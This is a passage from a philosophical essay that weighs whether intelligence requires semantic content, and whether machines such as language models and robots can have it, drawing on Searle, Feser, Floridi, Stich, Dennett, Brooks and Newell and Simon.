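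Cole gives a good reason to think that Searle is the wrong person to ask whether anyone in the room understands Chinese, but this does not show that the room contains anyone else to ask. A novel's narrator may also differ from the author in height and opinions, and we don't infer that the narrator exists. The physicist Roger Penrose imagined the room expanded to the size of India, with India's inhabitants doing the processing, and found it very implausible that this would produce a disembodied understanding that none of them was aware of. Defenders of the virtual mind can answer that brains would look just as unpromising if we did not already know what they can do. The room alone therefore does not refute the claim that running a program can create understanding, but people who make that claim need support beyond the quality of the answers.

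### From understanding to intelligence

In 1984, Searle gave a three-premise argument that programs are not enough for minds because syntax is not enough for semantic content. This argument is more general than his Chinese room story. The story supports the claim about syntax, since the man in the room has all the syntax he could need and still does not know what the symbols mean.

The conclusion of one argument is about understanding and that of the other is about minds, so neither is about intelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Searle's "main claim is about understanding, not intelligence or being quick-witted" when it discusses Daniel Dennett's complaint that the man in the room would be too slow to count as intelligent. If we met aliens who processed information a thousand times faster than we do, we would not conclude that we had never understood our own languages.

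Searle came closer to a claim about intelligence in the abstract of the 1980 paper, where he wrote that no program by itself is sufficient for thinking. But he also built the thought experiment so that the answers in Chinese are as good as a native speaker's. Anyone who defines intelligence by performance can therefore agree with everything he said about the man and still call the room intelligent. If we replace "minds" with "intelligence" in the 1984 argument, the premise that human minds have semantic contents has to become the premise that whatever is intelligent has them, which is the claim that needs support.

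### Feser's definition of intelligence

The philosopher Edward Feser tries to provide that support in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (Catholic World Report, February 2026), his reply to the *Nature* comment by Chen and his colleagues. He holds that intelligence consists of connected capacities to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions, and reason logically from one proposition to another. For example, someone with the concepts of a whale and a mammal can form the proposition that whales are mammals, and can infer from it that whales are warm-blooded if mammals are. Propositions can be true or false, so nothing could be intelligent in this sense without semantic content.

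Chen and his colleagues described general intelligence in terms of abilities in mathematics, language, science and other areas. Feser thinks these abilities follow from intelligence but do not constitute it. He compares them with the properties of water, which is clear and liquid at room temperature because of its chemical composition. Those properties do not make it water, since heavy water has them too but has a different essence. He adds that immaturity or brain damage can prevent an intelligent being from showing any ability in mathematics or language.

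The point about brain damage does not favour Feser's definition over its rivals. Performance definitions usually refer to what a system is able to do, and a pianist with a broken wrist still has the skill to play despite being temporarily unable to use it. Brain damage can also prevent someone from reasoning logically, which is part of what Feser thinks intelligence is. He is right to distinguish intelligence from its display on a given occasion, but defenders of performance definitions can do so too.

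He also accuses Chen and his colleagues of giving a circular definition of intelligence. Their definition refers to "cognitive tasks", and in one common usage a cognitive task is a task that requires intelligence. The charge is fair to their wording, but they could avoid it by listing the tasks. Some performance definitions don't have this problem. Legg and Hutter's measure refers only to signals, rewards and environments, so one can apply it without first knowing which tasks require intelligence.

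Feser's complaint that their definition is too broad is more serious. If you define gold as a yellowish metal, you cannot use the definition to show that what you have dug up is gold and not pyrite. Likewise, he argues, a definition that a mere simulation of intelligence would satisfy cannot show that a machine is really intelligent. This is a good objection if intelligence differs from a perfect simulation of it. We know that gold differs from pyrite because chemists can tell us what gold is, independently of its colour. But Feser and his opponents disagree about what intelligence is, independently of what it achieves.

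Some things are hard to distinguish from their simulations. Searle often pointed out that no one mistakes a computer simulation of the weather for weather, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether an artificial heart simulates a heart or is a heart made of different material. David Chalmers answers that a simulation of something is a real instance of it whenever being that kind of thing depends only on how the parts of a system work together. A simulated storm does not get anyone wet, but a valid proof produced by a computer is still a proof. People who define intelligence by performance think it is more like the proof than the storm.

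Feser thinks that AI only simulates intelligence, and that we know this in the same way we know that stage magic is not real magic. David Copperfield and Penn and Teller use sleight of hand and illusions, so they are not performing real magic, however good the show is. We know this from the kind of methods they use, not from weighing two explanations of what happened on stage. Similarly, Feser argues, computers respond to the physical properties of the symbols they process and not to what those symbols mean to us. He explains that the word "love" on a page usually expresses the concept of love, so a program sensitive only to the letters can still produce the kind of sentence a person might write.

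The comparison works because real magic would have to happen by magical means. A coin that vanishes up a sleeve has not magically vanished. But many achievements do not depend on how they are brought about. A patient cured by a new drug is really cured, even if the drug works differently from the old one. The comparison counts against AI only if we already believe that intelligence depends on the right means, and that these include a grasp of meaning.

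The first commenter on the essay complained that Feser begs the question, just as he accuses his opponents of doing. This is partly right. His criticisms of Chen and his colleagues do not depend on his own definition of intelligence, and he admits that they may well disagree with it. But his further claim that we already know AI is not intelligent does depend on that definition. He does little more than state it in the essay, and refers readers to his book *Immortal Souls* for a defence.

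The definition also implies that either dogs have abstract concepts and propositions or they are not intelligent, which some people will not like. Other readers in the same comments disagreed about dogs. One thought a dog's intelligence was comparable to a toddler's, and another said a dog is not intelligent because it does not think.

Searle gave behaviour more weight than Feser does. He agreed with his critics that we would find it irresistible to credit a robot with intentional states if it behaved just like a person and we knew nothing more about it. He thought we would change our minds only when we learned that a formal program explained its behaviour. Searle therefore treated humanlike behaviour as evidence of intentional states, but he held that facts about the mechanism could override it. He also thought Turing's worry about how we know other people think was beside the point. Searle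 was asking what we credit people with when we say they understand something, and he held that it must be more than computation and its results, since those can occur without understanding.

### Haugeland on commitment

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Haugeland held that true intelligence and states that mean anything both require the capacity for "a kind of commitment in how one lives". The entry describes this commitment as love, not a belief that something is so.

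Perhaps a state can be about something, and be mistaken about it, only if it belongs to someone for whom getting things right matters. If a chess program makes a losing move, the move doesn't matter to the program, though it may annoy the programmer. A person who cares about playing well regrets a blunder and tries to avoid repeating it. Perhaps we should hesitate to call a system intelligent if it makes no difference to the system whether it succeeds.

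Even if this is correct, it does not quite establish the first premise. Haugeland claims that intelligence and semantics both require commitment, and it doesn't follow that one requires the other. Bread and pancakes both require flour, but you can make bread without making pancakes. We would also need to show that whatever has the right kind of commitment has states with semantic content. This is plausible, since it is hard to be committed to something without having any thoughts about it.

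Haugeland disagreed with Searle about the Chinese Room. He thought that Searle's failure to understand Chinese was irrelevant because Searle was only implementing another mind, and what is true of the implementer need not be true of the mind. He also argued that we can make sense of a computer as executing a program only if we think of its processor as responding to the instructions as meaningful. His view therefore rules out machines that have no stake in anything, but gives no reason to rule out machines in general. Searle, for his own reasons, also allowed in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990) that we might be able to build a thinking machine out of silicon chips or vacuum tubes.

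### Floridi on agency without intelligence

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, accepts that AI systems are very successful but denies that this makes them intelligent. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), he wrote that language models work on the formal structure of texts, not their meaning, and that they do not think, reason or understand. In his view, we have "decoupled the ability to act successfully from the need to be intelligent". Until recently, the only things that acted successfully and learned to do better were animals, people, and things people took for spirits or gods. AI systems can also learn to act more successfully, unlike a sea wave, which changes a beach but cannot learn to change it better. Floridi thinks AI systems do this without any intelligence.

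Some of Floridi's evidence in 2023 came from the models' mistakes. For example, when he asked ChatGPT for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter, it did not answer "Laura". He expected developers to correct most such errors, and his position does not depend on them. Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, the abstract of a later lecture by Floridi, mentions no mistakes. It describes AI as systems that act effectively and solve problems "without any understanding, intention, or genuine reasoning". Better performance would not refute this, because Floridi already grants that these systems perform well.

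Floridi's account explains why people could rely on performance as a sign of intelligence for so long. If only people who understood a subject could write a decent essay about it, a decent essay was good evidence of understanding. It stops being good evidence once there is another way to produce one. But this supports the first premise only if intelligence includes understanding, which Floridi mostly assumes. Legg and Hutter could accept everything he says about how the systems work and describe them as intelligent but lacking understanding.

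In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Maud van Lier objects that a language model does not produce meaningful text by itself. It needs a user who writes a suitable prompt, checks the result, and asks for corrections. The agent that writes the text is therefore a collaboration between a person and a machine, with the person in charge. Because the person has to understand the text, we have not separated successful action from intelligence.

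Van Lier is right that a person's intelligence often contributes to what a model produces. But the need for a prompt proves little, since a student in an examination also writes nothing until she receives a question, and we give her the credit for the answer. Supervision matters more, but its extent varies. Van Lier herself describes laboratories in which an AI system generates hypotheses, designs experiments and carries them out on a robotic platform. Her objection weakens as people have less to do. She also concedes a good deal to Floridi by accepting that the model itself generates text without understanding.

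Her second objection concerns the word "agent". In earlier work with J. W. Sanders, Floridi counted anything that initiates a change in its surroundings as an agent, so a man called Jan and an earthquake both qualified. Van Lier replies that if earthquakes are agents, we learn little about AI systems by calling them agents. She would reserve the word for things that have some control over what they do. But even if Floridi agreed to call the systems something else, he could still say that they succeed without understanding anything.

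### Does a computer have even syntax of its own?

Feser and Floridi both assume, as Searle did in 1980, that computers deal only with the form of symbols. Searle later decided that even this attributed too much to computers, and in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990) he argued that a computer does not even have syntax of its own.

Turing defined computation in terms of operations on 0s and 1s. Inside a computer there are only physical states that engineers treat as 0s and 1s. These are usually voltages, but they need not be. Ned Block described a logic gate that used cats, mice and cheese, and another writer suggested pigeons that had learned to peck in the right order. Searle points out that nobody thinks you could make a carburettor out of pigeons, because a carburettor has to have a certain physical effect. If being a computer requires only that someone can assign 0s and 1s to a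 thing's states, then anything can be a computer.

Searle's example was the wall behind him. It contained an enormous number of moving molecules, and he thought some pattern in their movements must have the same structure as Wordstar, an early word-processing program. On the standard definition, the wall was therefore running Wordstar. A big enough wall would be running every program, including any program the brain runs. We would then learn nothing about the mind by learning that the brain is a computer.

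According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chalmers, Block and Haugeland answered that a real computer must both match a program on one occasion and support the right *counterfactuals*, which are statements about what would have happened if something had been different. Suppose a typist presses J and a J appears on the screen. If the computer is running Wordstar, a K would have appeared if the typist had pressed K. We can pair the movements of molecules in a wall with the steps of the program that displayed the J, but this gives us no reason to think the molecules would have moved in the right way for a K. Haugeland added that there must be reliable ways of writing symbols into a computer and reading them back, and a wall has none.

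This seems to solve the problem of the wall. Searle had already admitted in the same address that a tighter definition of computation could probably do so. He thought the deeper problem was that syntax would still depend on someone's interpretation. A simple circuit with two input wires and one output wire shows what he may have had in mind. Each wire can have a high or a low voltage, and the output is high only when both inputs are high.

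| Inputs | Output | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |

The first two columns contain all the counterfactuals, which are true of the circuit whatever anyone thinks about it and are enough to distinguish it from a wall. But if high means 1, the circuit computes "and", because the output is 1 only when both inputs are. If high means 0, it computes "or", because the output is 1 when at least one input is. We can't tell from the voltages which of these is correct.

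The philosopher John Preston defends a more modest version of Searle's claim in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*. He objects to the word "observer" because whether a machine is computing depends on whether its designers assigned digits to its basic states, not on whether anyone is looking at it or what they think. He compares this with money. Whether a piece of paper is a banknote is an objective matter, but it depends on what someone at a central bank once did. Similarly, it can be an objective fact that a circuit computes "and", although a physicist could not discover this from the circuit alone.

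Preston's version supports the second premise. If a machine's states count as 1s and 0s only because its designers decided so, it is hard to see how running a program could by itself give those states a meaning independent of people. But it does not show that the machine lacks content from another source. A robot that can find its way out of a burning building will do so whichever voltage its designers call 1. If its states are about the fire and the door, this may be because of how they are connected to the fire and the door rather than the program we use to describe them.

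None of this bears directly on the first premise. Even if a computer's syntax came entirely from its designers, we would still have to ask whether intelligence needs content that does not come from designers.

### Is the real issue consciousness?

In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers concluded from Searle's later writings that Searle's real concern was consciousness. Searle thought that original content requires consciousness and that computers lack it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dennett similarly thought that Searle had confused the claim that we cannot get semantics from syntax with the claim that we cannot get consciousness of semantics from syntax.

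In the Chinese room thought experiment, Searle asks what it would be like to be in the room and finds it obvious that he would understand no Chinese. The philosopher Larry Hauser objected that someone might understand Chinese without being aware of it. If so, the thought experiment shows at most that Searle would have no experience of understanding.

A better test of whether the man understands Chinese is how he acts on what he reads, rather than how things seem to him. Suppose someone passes him a note in Chinese that says the building is on fire. He will look up the shapes, hand back a suitable reply, and stay in his chair. If the note were in English, he would run. Defenders of the systems reply will say that the man is still the wrong thing to test, but his ignorance of Chinese is more than a missing feeling of understanding. A response to the biologist John Maynard Smith in The New York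 Review of Books also states the argument's conclusion without relying on consciousness, saying that a program cannot by itself guarantee mental contents, "conscious or otherwise".

We also have reasons to distinguish understanding from consciousness. We say that toddlers and dogs understand some of what they hear, and it is not clear that this is a claim about their hidden experiences. The Stanford entry describes someone who correctly answers "12" when asked "What's the sum of 5 and 7?" but consciously experiences hearing a question about 10 and 14. If this person always responded correctly to what people said, we might well conclude that the odd experiences made no difference to whether he understood them.

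If we set consciousness aside, the first premise requires only that an intelligent thing have states that are about something and can be right or wrong about it. This is easier to believe than the claim that it must have experiences. When a chess player spots a threat to her queen, her thought about the threat helps explain why she moves the queen, and we can give this explanation without mentioning what it feels like to play chess. Feser's definition in his reply to Chen and his colleagues does not mention consciousness either.

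But the second premise becomes harder to defend. If content requires consciousness, people who are sure that programs cannot produce experiences can be equally sure that they cannot produce content. If it does not, a machine might have content because of how its states are connected with each other or with the world, as many philosophers hold. Searle's opponents could then accept the first premise and argue that some machines satisfy it.

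It is difficult to avoid this by keeping content tied to consciousness and insisting that intelligence requires both, because Searle allowed that a system without understanding could behave exactly like one with it. Natural selection favours animals because of what they do. If understanding made no difference to behaviour, it could not have helped our ancestors survive, and the ability to find food and avoid predators could have evolved without it. We would then need another reason to think that intelligence requires understanding.

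## The case that intelligent behaviour can be explained without semantic content

Searle argued that a computer responds only to the form of symbols, whereas a person knows what they mean. But several philosophers of mind concluded that the processes inside our heads also respond only to form. If they are right, responding only to form does not disqualify a machine from being intelligent, because the same is true of us. Some went further and argued that a science of the mind can do without semantic content, which would leave little reason to require it for intelligence.

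### Fodor's formality condition

In an essay included in Haugeland's *Mind Design*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor (1980) started from the view that thinking involves inner representations. On this view, to think that Marvin is melancholy, you must have a representation in your head with that content. If the representation were about Sam instead, you would be having a different thought.

Fodor then added the *formality condition*, that mental processes respond only to the formal properties of representations. These are the properties we can specify without mentioning truth, reference or meaning. He admitted that this was not very clear, and resorted to saying, metaphorically, that mental processes respond to something like the shapes of representations.

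His reason was that people's actions depend on how they represent things to themselves. Oedipus courts Jocasta when he thinks of her as "Jocasta", but not when he thinks of her as "my mother". Both descriptions refer to the same woman, so what they refer to cannot explain the difference in his behaviour, but a difference in form between the two inner symbols can. Whether a representation is true makes no difference to the process either. Macbeth reaches for a hallucinated dagger just as he would reach for a real one.

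Fodor drew the same conclusion about machines, and sounded much like Searle, whose Chinese Room appeared in the same journal that year. Suppose a computer is asked which National League pitcher has won the most games since Dizzy Dean, and it types that Robin Roberts won 28. Fodor denied that the computer had referred to Roberts. "The machine doesn't know what it's talking about, and it doesn't care," he wrote. But he thought that his own belief that Roberts won 28 is about Roberts, although the processes in his head are just as formal. He supposed that the difference lay in how he and Roberts are situated in the world, and he doubted that psychologists would ever build a science of such relations.

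The formality condition is therefore compatible with the first premise. A vending machine responds to the size and weight of a coin, and accepts a good forgery for the same reasons that it accepts a real coin, but real coins still exist. In the same way, our thoughts may have content even if the processes that operate on them would run identically without it. But if Fodor is right, the fact that a computer responds only to form is not enough to show that it lacks intelligence. People who deny that it is intelligent have to say what else we have, and why intelligence needs it.

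### Stich's proposal to drop content

If mental processes never respond to content, it is puzzling that psychologists mention it in their laws. Devitt (1991), in *Why Fodor Can't Have It Both Ways*, calls this "Stich's puzzle", after the philosopher Stephen Stich. In his 1983 book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*, Stich argued that psychologists should stop including content in their laws.

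Stich called his proposal the *syntactic theory of mind*. As Aydede (1993) explains in *Syntax, Content, and Functionalism*, the theory pairs each of a person's cognitive states with a string of symbols, so that the causal relations among the states match the formal relations among the strings. Suppose psychologists label one brain state `R`, another `if R then U`, and a third `U`. They may find that drops on a window tend to produce `R`, that people in both `R` and `if R then U` tend to enter `U`, and that people in `U` tend to pick up an umbrella. They can then predict who will pick up an umbrella without assuming that any of these states is about rain. The strings are the psychologists' labels, and Stich did not insist that the brain contains anything like written sentences.

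His main argument was that content is too unstable for science. In *A Content Theory of Belief*, a chapter of the book, he claimed that we describe someone's belief by comparing it to one that we might have ourselves. According to Aydede, Stich thought that we consider whether the two beliefs have similar causes and effects, belong to similar networks of other beliefs, and refer to the same things. How much each of these counts depends on the occasion, so descriptions of belief are vague, and they also depend on who is giving them. They work worst for those least like us, such as small children, animals and people with brain damage, so a psychology that relied on them would miss patterns that these minds share with ours.

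*Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, another chapter of Stich (1983), supports this with the case of Mrs T, who had worked for Stich's family when he was a child. The assassination of President McKinley in 1901 deeply shocked her as a young woman, and she still talked about it in her sixties. In her seventies she began to lose her memory. A few weeks before she died, when asked what had happened to McKinley, she could still answer that he was assassinated. But she could not say whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination is, or whether she herself had died.

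Stich asked people to suppose that Mrs T's illness had erased memories but left her reasoning intact. Nearly everyone said that she no longer believed that McKinley was assassinated. Yet on this supposition, the state that led her to say that he was had not changed, and it would have interacted with her other memories just as before if they had been restored. As Aydede explains, Stich thought the syntactic theory could account for an inference she could still make. If she also accepted the conditional "If McKinley was assassinated, he was buried in Ohio", she would conclude that he was buried in Ohio. A psychologist who appeals only to the form of mental states can explain this in the same way for Mrs T as for anyone else, whereas one who appeals to their content has to say that she lacked the belief from which she seemed to be reasoning.

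The case shows that a pattern of inference can survive the loss of meaning, but a defender of the first premise can also use the case as evidence. Mrs T resembles the man in the Chinese Room, since she produces a correct sentence without knowing what it means. She also could do little with the sentence, and could not have told a schoolchild why the country went into mourning or worked out that McKinley would not stand for election again. Most of the intelligent behaviour that used to accompany the content disappeared with it, which suggests that our judgements about content are more useful to psychology than Stich supposed.

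Stich's second argument, in *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax* (Stich 2011), does not depend on such judgements. It starts from the principle that exact physical duplicates must share all the psychological states that explain behaviour. If someone made an atom-for-atom copy of a woman this morning, both she and the copy would think "I was born in Leeds", but only her thought would be true. They would move and speak in the same way in the same circumstances, so the truth of her thought seems to play no part in explaining what she does. This is convincing if behaviour consists of movements. But if both set off for the woman's house, only she would be going home, and we might want psychologists to explain why people go home.

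### Does syntax escape the problems of content?

Aydede argues that Stich's theory has the same defects that Stich found in content. Stich classifies a state by its whole pattern of possible causes and effects, including its links with the senses and with movement. Two people are unlikely to have exactly the same pattern, so we again have to judge whether their states are similar enough to count as the same. Aydede reports that Devitt also doubted whether such a classification is syntactic at all. In Devitt's view, if we classify states partly by how they connect with stimuli and behaviour, we are describing a limited kind of meaning and calling it syntax.

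Aydede also thinks that psychologists could not start without mentioning content. To find out which state to label `R`, they would have to begin by guessing that people who see drops on the window believe that it is raining. This is probably true of how researchers arrive at a theory, but they might still be able to remove the references to rain once the theory is finished.

Stich later changed his mind, concluding with some hesitation in *Replies to Critics* that content does have a place in scientific psychology. He admits that he had assumed "rather naïvely" that all serious psychology would gradually turn into computational theories. Instead, psychologists who study biased judgement, or how children come to understand other minds, talk constantly about beliefs and desires, and their work is flourishing. He has also become suspicious of the method behind the case of Mrs T, because it relied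 on his own reactions and those of a few colleagues and students, and other people's may differ.

Stich's change of mind leaves the syntactic theory without its best-known advocate, but it does not show that the theory's opponents are right about intelligence. Economists find it useful to say that the market expects a rise in interest rates, without believing that the market has thoughts. Similarly, psychologists may find talk of beliefs indispensable in practice even if form alone explains intelligent behaviour.

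### Syntactic engines

Fodor and Stich leave us to explain how we so often do what the meaning of a situation calls for if our brains respond only to form. When someone shouts "Fire!", for example, we run for the door.

Daniel Dennett had worked on this problem since the 1960s. In *overview of my work in philosophy* (2010), he recalls coming to see the brain as a *syntactic engine* that mimics a *semantic engine*. A semantic engine would respond to meanings themselves. Dennett thought that no brain could do that, but evolution could produce brains that reliably behaved as though they did. For example, a frog snaps at small dark things that move. Where frogs live, most of these are insects, so the frog behaves as though it could recognise food. But it will also snap at a pellet that a researcher flicks past it, which shows that it is responding to something simpler.

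People who accept the first premise may feel that Dennett leaves out what matters most, because when we read a sentence we seem to grasp its meaning, not just behave as if we did. But that experience doesn't tell us how the brain produces it, and neurons certainly respond to chemical and electrical signals. Dennett's view therefore poses some difficulty for the premise. If a good enough imitation of a semantic engine has states with content, then a machine that imitates one equally well might have them too. If it doesn't, then people have no such states either, and the first premise would imply that people are not intelligent. To avoid both conclusions, a defender of the premise has to say, with Fodor, that our states have content for some reason other than how the brain processes them, and then explain why a machine's states could not have content for the same reason.

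*Semantic engines* (Haugeland, 1981) introduced the approach to the mind that treats thinking as symbol manipulation. Haugeland summed up the hope behind it by saying that if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself. The device that derives correct sums in Hofstadter's hyphen system is a small example.

Haugeland's summary holds only if the rules and the meanings fit each other, which they did not in the variant with a false axiom. In arithmetic we can prove that they fit. Nobody has written down axioms for comforting a frightened child or finding a leak, and if a brain has rules that fit these situations, something must have produced the fit. Dennett's answer is evolution and learning. Haugeland's summary explains how attention to form can be enough once the fit exists, which is what those who deny the first premise need, but it does not make the fit easier to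 achieve.

### Piccinini on computation without representation

Many philosophers have assumed that computing means operating on representations, so that if the mind computes, its states must be about something. *Computation without Representation* (Gualtiero Piccinini, 2008) rejects this assumption. On his account, a mechanism computes if its function is to turn certain inputs into certain outputs according to a rule, and if it responds only to the relevant differences between the inputs. A mechanism's function is what it is for, as a heart is for pumping blood. A machine that puts surnames in alphabetical order performs the same computation when it sorts a list of nonsense words.

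Piccinini holds that brains would not need to represent things in order to compute, though he does not deny that they do represent things. If he is right, someone can explain intelligent behaviour as the result of computation without assuming that any state involved has content.

The logic gate from the discussion of Searle poses a problem for this view, because it computes "and" if high means 1 and "or" if high means 0. The philosopher Oron Shagrir and others conclude that the physical facts about a mechanism do not determine what it computes, so we also need to know what its states represent.

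One reply is that we don't have to choose between "and" and "or", because "the output is high only if both inputs are high" and "the output is low if at least one input is low" describe the same behaviour. Joe Dewhurst holds roughly this view. He thinks the gate performs one computation, which we can specify by its voltages, and that "and" and "or" are two labels for it.

Shagrir has a harder case, in which the gate distinguishes three ranges of voltage.

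| Inputs | Output | If only high counts as 1 | If medium and high both count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| both high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| one high, one low | medium | 1, 0 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| both low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

In every other case, the output is medium. The gate computes "and" if we group medium with low, and "or" if we group medium with high. This time we have not swapped the names of the two digits, since the inputs in the second row are the same digits on either grouping and only the output differs.

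Piccinini's best answer is that the gate's function depends on the machine it belongs to. Suppose its output goes to the lock of a bank vault, which opens only for a high voltage. Medium and low voltages both leave the vault shut, so it opens only if both inputs are high, and the gate works as an "and" gate. If the same gate is instead connected to a bell that rings for any voltage above low, the bell rings if either input is high, and the gate works as an "or" gate. We can learn all this by observing the lock and the bell, without asking what any voltage means.

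I think this answer is sufficient for the gate, because whatever remains undecided makes no difference to what the machine does. It may be less satisfying for a brain. Psychologists usually begin with questions that are already about things in the world, such as how people see edges or recognise faces, rather than with how tissue converts one pattern of firing into another.

### Egan's view of content

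Frances Egan accepts this but gives content no place in the mechanism. She argues that a computational theory has a mathematical core, which specifies the function that some part of the brain computes. Suppose that a mechanism in the visual system takes a grid of values and finds where they change most sharply. When the values come from light falling on the eye, sharp changes usually mark the edges of objects, so we say that the mechanism represents edges. If the same mechanism were connected to the ear, it would perform the same operation, but we would no longer say that it represents edges. Egan calls such descriptions of content a *gloss* on the mathematical theory.

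As Stich summarises her view, the gloss connects the mathematics to the ability we wanted to explain. Without it, we would know what the mechanism computes but not why computing it helps anyone to see. The content in the gloss also differs from the kind Mrs T lost. It depends on which features of the surroundings a state tracks, and Mrs T's visual system would have kept tracking edges after she had forgotten what death is.

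If content is a gloss, the content we assign to states of the visual system depends partly on what we are trying to explain, so those states do not have content in quite the strong sense that the first premise requires. But Egan's account mainly concerns abilities such as vision. According to Stich, she thinks other branches of psychology do rely on beliefs and desires, so we cannot simply extend the account to planning a holiday or proving a theorem.

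### Brooks's robots, and minds without content

The roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots that moved around ordinary rooms. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he argued that robots of the time were slow and clumsy because they first built a detailed model of their surroundings and then planned what to do in it. His own robots had layers of simple behaviours that ran at the same time. One layer steered away from obstacles, another made the robot wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. No part of the robot contained a map, and Brooks advised using the world as its own best model instead.

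His student Jonathan Connell built a robot called Herbert, which collected empty drink cans from offices at MIT. One behaviour drove Herbert towards things that looked like tables. Another turned it to face anything shaped like a can. When the wheels stopped, the arm reached out, and when something broke an infrared beam between the fingers, the hand closed. None of these behaviours sent the others information about what it had detected. The arm started because the wheels had stopped, and usually they had stopped because there was a can ahead.

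Herbert shows that a series of well-timed and apparently purposeful actions does not require a central model of the world. It is less clear whether Herbert shows that such actions require no content. One could say that the broken beam represents an object between the fingers, and Brooks knew that some people would insist on finding implicit representations in his robots. He could answer that we can understand the hand well enough as something that closes when the light is interrupted. That answer works as long as everything the robot has to deal with is in front of it. Herbert could not decide to leave a can until tomorrow, or skip an office because it noticed that someone had tidied up there on Friday. To do such things, a system must be sensitive to what is absent, past or merely possible, so the world can no longer serve as its own model.

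Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin make a similar claim about living things in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013). They argue that *basic minds*, including those of human infants and many animals, have no content, and that much skilled adult activity also happens without it. They use "content" in a demanding sense, for something that can be true or false, accurate or inaccurate. The number of rings in a tree correlates with its age, for example, but the rings have no content in this sense. Hutto and Myin think too many philosophers have inferred content from this kind of correlation without explaining how correlation gives rise to it.

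One example is the female cricket, which finds a mate by following his song. Her ears are built so that the sound is stronger on the side nearer the male, and she turns to that side. The mechanism works only with songs that have the right rhythm, so she doesn't have to identify the song first and then work out where it is coming from. We can explain how she reaches the male by describing her ears, her legs and the song. It adds nothing to the explanation to say that she has a state that is true if and only if there is a male to the left.

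Critics can point to cases in which perception itself seems to be inaccurate. Two equal lines can look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to a viewer who has measured them. Hutto and Myin can reply that only a judgement is true or false, and that the viewer is merely inclined to judge the lines unequal. This reply is coherent, but they still have to explain why the inclination is so specific and so persistent.

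Hutto and Myin think that people acquire content with language and with shared practices in which they make claims and correct each other's. Their view therefore contradicts the first premise only if we call creatures like the cricket intelligent. If we reserve the word for creatures that can do arithmetic or argue about politics, their view is compatible with the premise, because they think these creatures have content.

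### Why does behaviour succeed?

An account of someone's brain that mentions only form might explain every movement she makes, but it seems to leave out why her movements succeed. Suppose a woman reaches the chemist's five minutes before it closes and buys aspirin. The account would explain her steps equally well if the shop had burned down the night before. To explain why she got the aspirin, we want to add that she correctly believed the shop was open until six.

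Semantic content also lets us explain what different people have in common. Suppose three customers all reach a shop before it closes. One had read the sign on the door, another had telephoned, and a third had asked a neighbour. Quite different things happened in their eyes and ears, and perhaps in their brains, but they all arrived in time because they knew when the shop closed. A psychologist who could not refer to closing times would have to explain each arrival separately, and would miss what the three had in common.

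Those who deny that we need content can add facts about the surroundings. The woman's legs carried her along a certain road, and at the end of it was an open shop. They can then appeal to history, as Dennett does, to explain why such things happen regularly. Evolution favoured brains whose formal processes suited the world, and learning adjusts them further. This seems to be all the explanation we need for Herbert and for the cricket, which succeeds because almost everything that sounds like a male cricket is one.

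This kind of answer is harder to give for the customers, because none of their ancestors depended on this shop's opening hours. The deniers could say that each customer has a state that matches the closing time, as tree rings match the age of a tree, and that a match is not yet content. But suppose the shop has started closing at half past five. The customers who have not heard will all turn up late for the same reason, and their states no longer match the closing time. The deniers would have to say that each of these customers is in a state that would have suited a shop that closed at six, and it is difficult to see how this differs from saying that they are mistaken about when it closes.

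So the deniers' case is strong for abilities that depend on what is present, but much weaker for abilities that depend on information about particular things out of reach. Even for the latter, their opponents have not quite established the first premise, because an explanation of a system's success may need to mention content without showing that the content belongs to the system itself. For example, we cannot explain why the hyphen device always gets its sums right without mentioning addition, yet nobody concludes that its strings are about numbers apart from our reading of them.

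## The case that machines can have semantic content

Many defenders of machine intelligence accept that intelligence requires states that mean something, but think that machines can have such states. They need to explain what makes a state meaningful, because otherwise we cannot check whether a machine has meaningful states. Their explanations differ, and under some of them a language model would have semantic content but a robot would not.

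### Symbols that stand for things

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of AI's founders, disagreed with the common criticism that early AI shuffled meaningless marks. Their *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976) proposed the *physical symbol system hypothesis*, which holds that a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. Such a system contains symbols, combines them into expressions, and runs processes that create, change and destroy those expressions. If the hypothesis is right, anything with general intelligence is a physical symbol system, and any such system can show general intelligence if it is large enough and suitably organized.

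Newell and Simon also required that symbols stand for things. An expression *designates* an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. For example, SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd developed at MIT in 1968, took typed instructions such as "Pick up a big red block" and carried them out among virtual blocks, cones and balls (Coelho Mollo and Millière, *The Vector Grounding Problem*, 2023). Because the program could find and move a virtual block when given the word "block", the word designated the block. Schank's restaurant program had no hamburgers to find or move, so by Newell and Simon's standard, its symbol for a hamburger designated at most some other data in the program.

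According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a 2002 paper by Simon and Eisenstadt still defended the idea that computers can understand. They held that understanding a word means using an *intension*, which determines what the word applies to. They discussed three programs and concluded that computers do understand, because the machines learn intensions by associating words with what their sensors detect. They also thought it easier to establish understanding in a machine than in a person, since we can see exactly how the machine works.

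However, designation is a weak relation. A thermostat's behavior depends on the temperature of the room, but few people would say it has a view about the temperature. The definition also leaves error unexplained. If an expression designates whatever it connects the system to, it is hard to see how the system could use it to misrepresent something.

### What would make a state about hamburgers?

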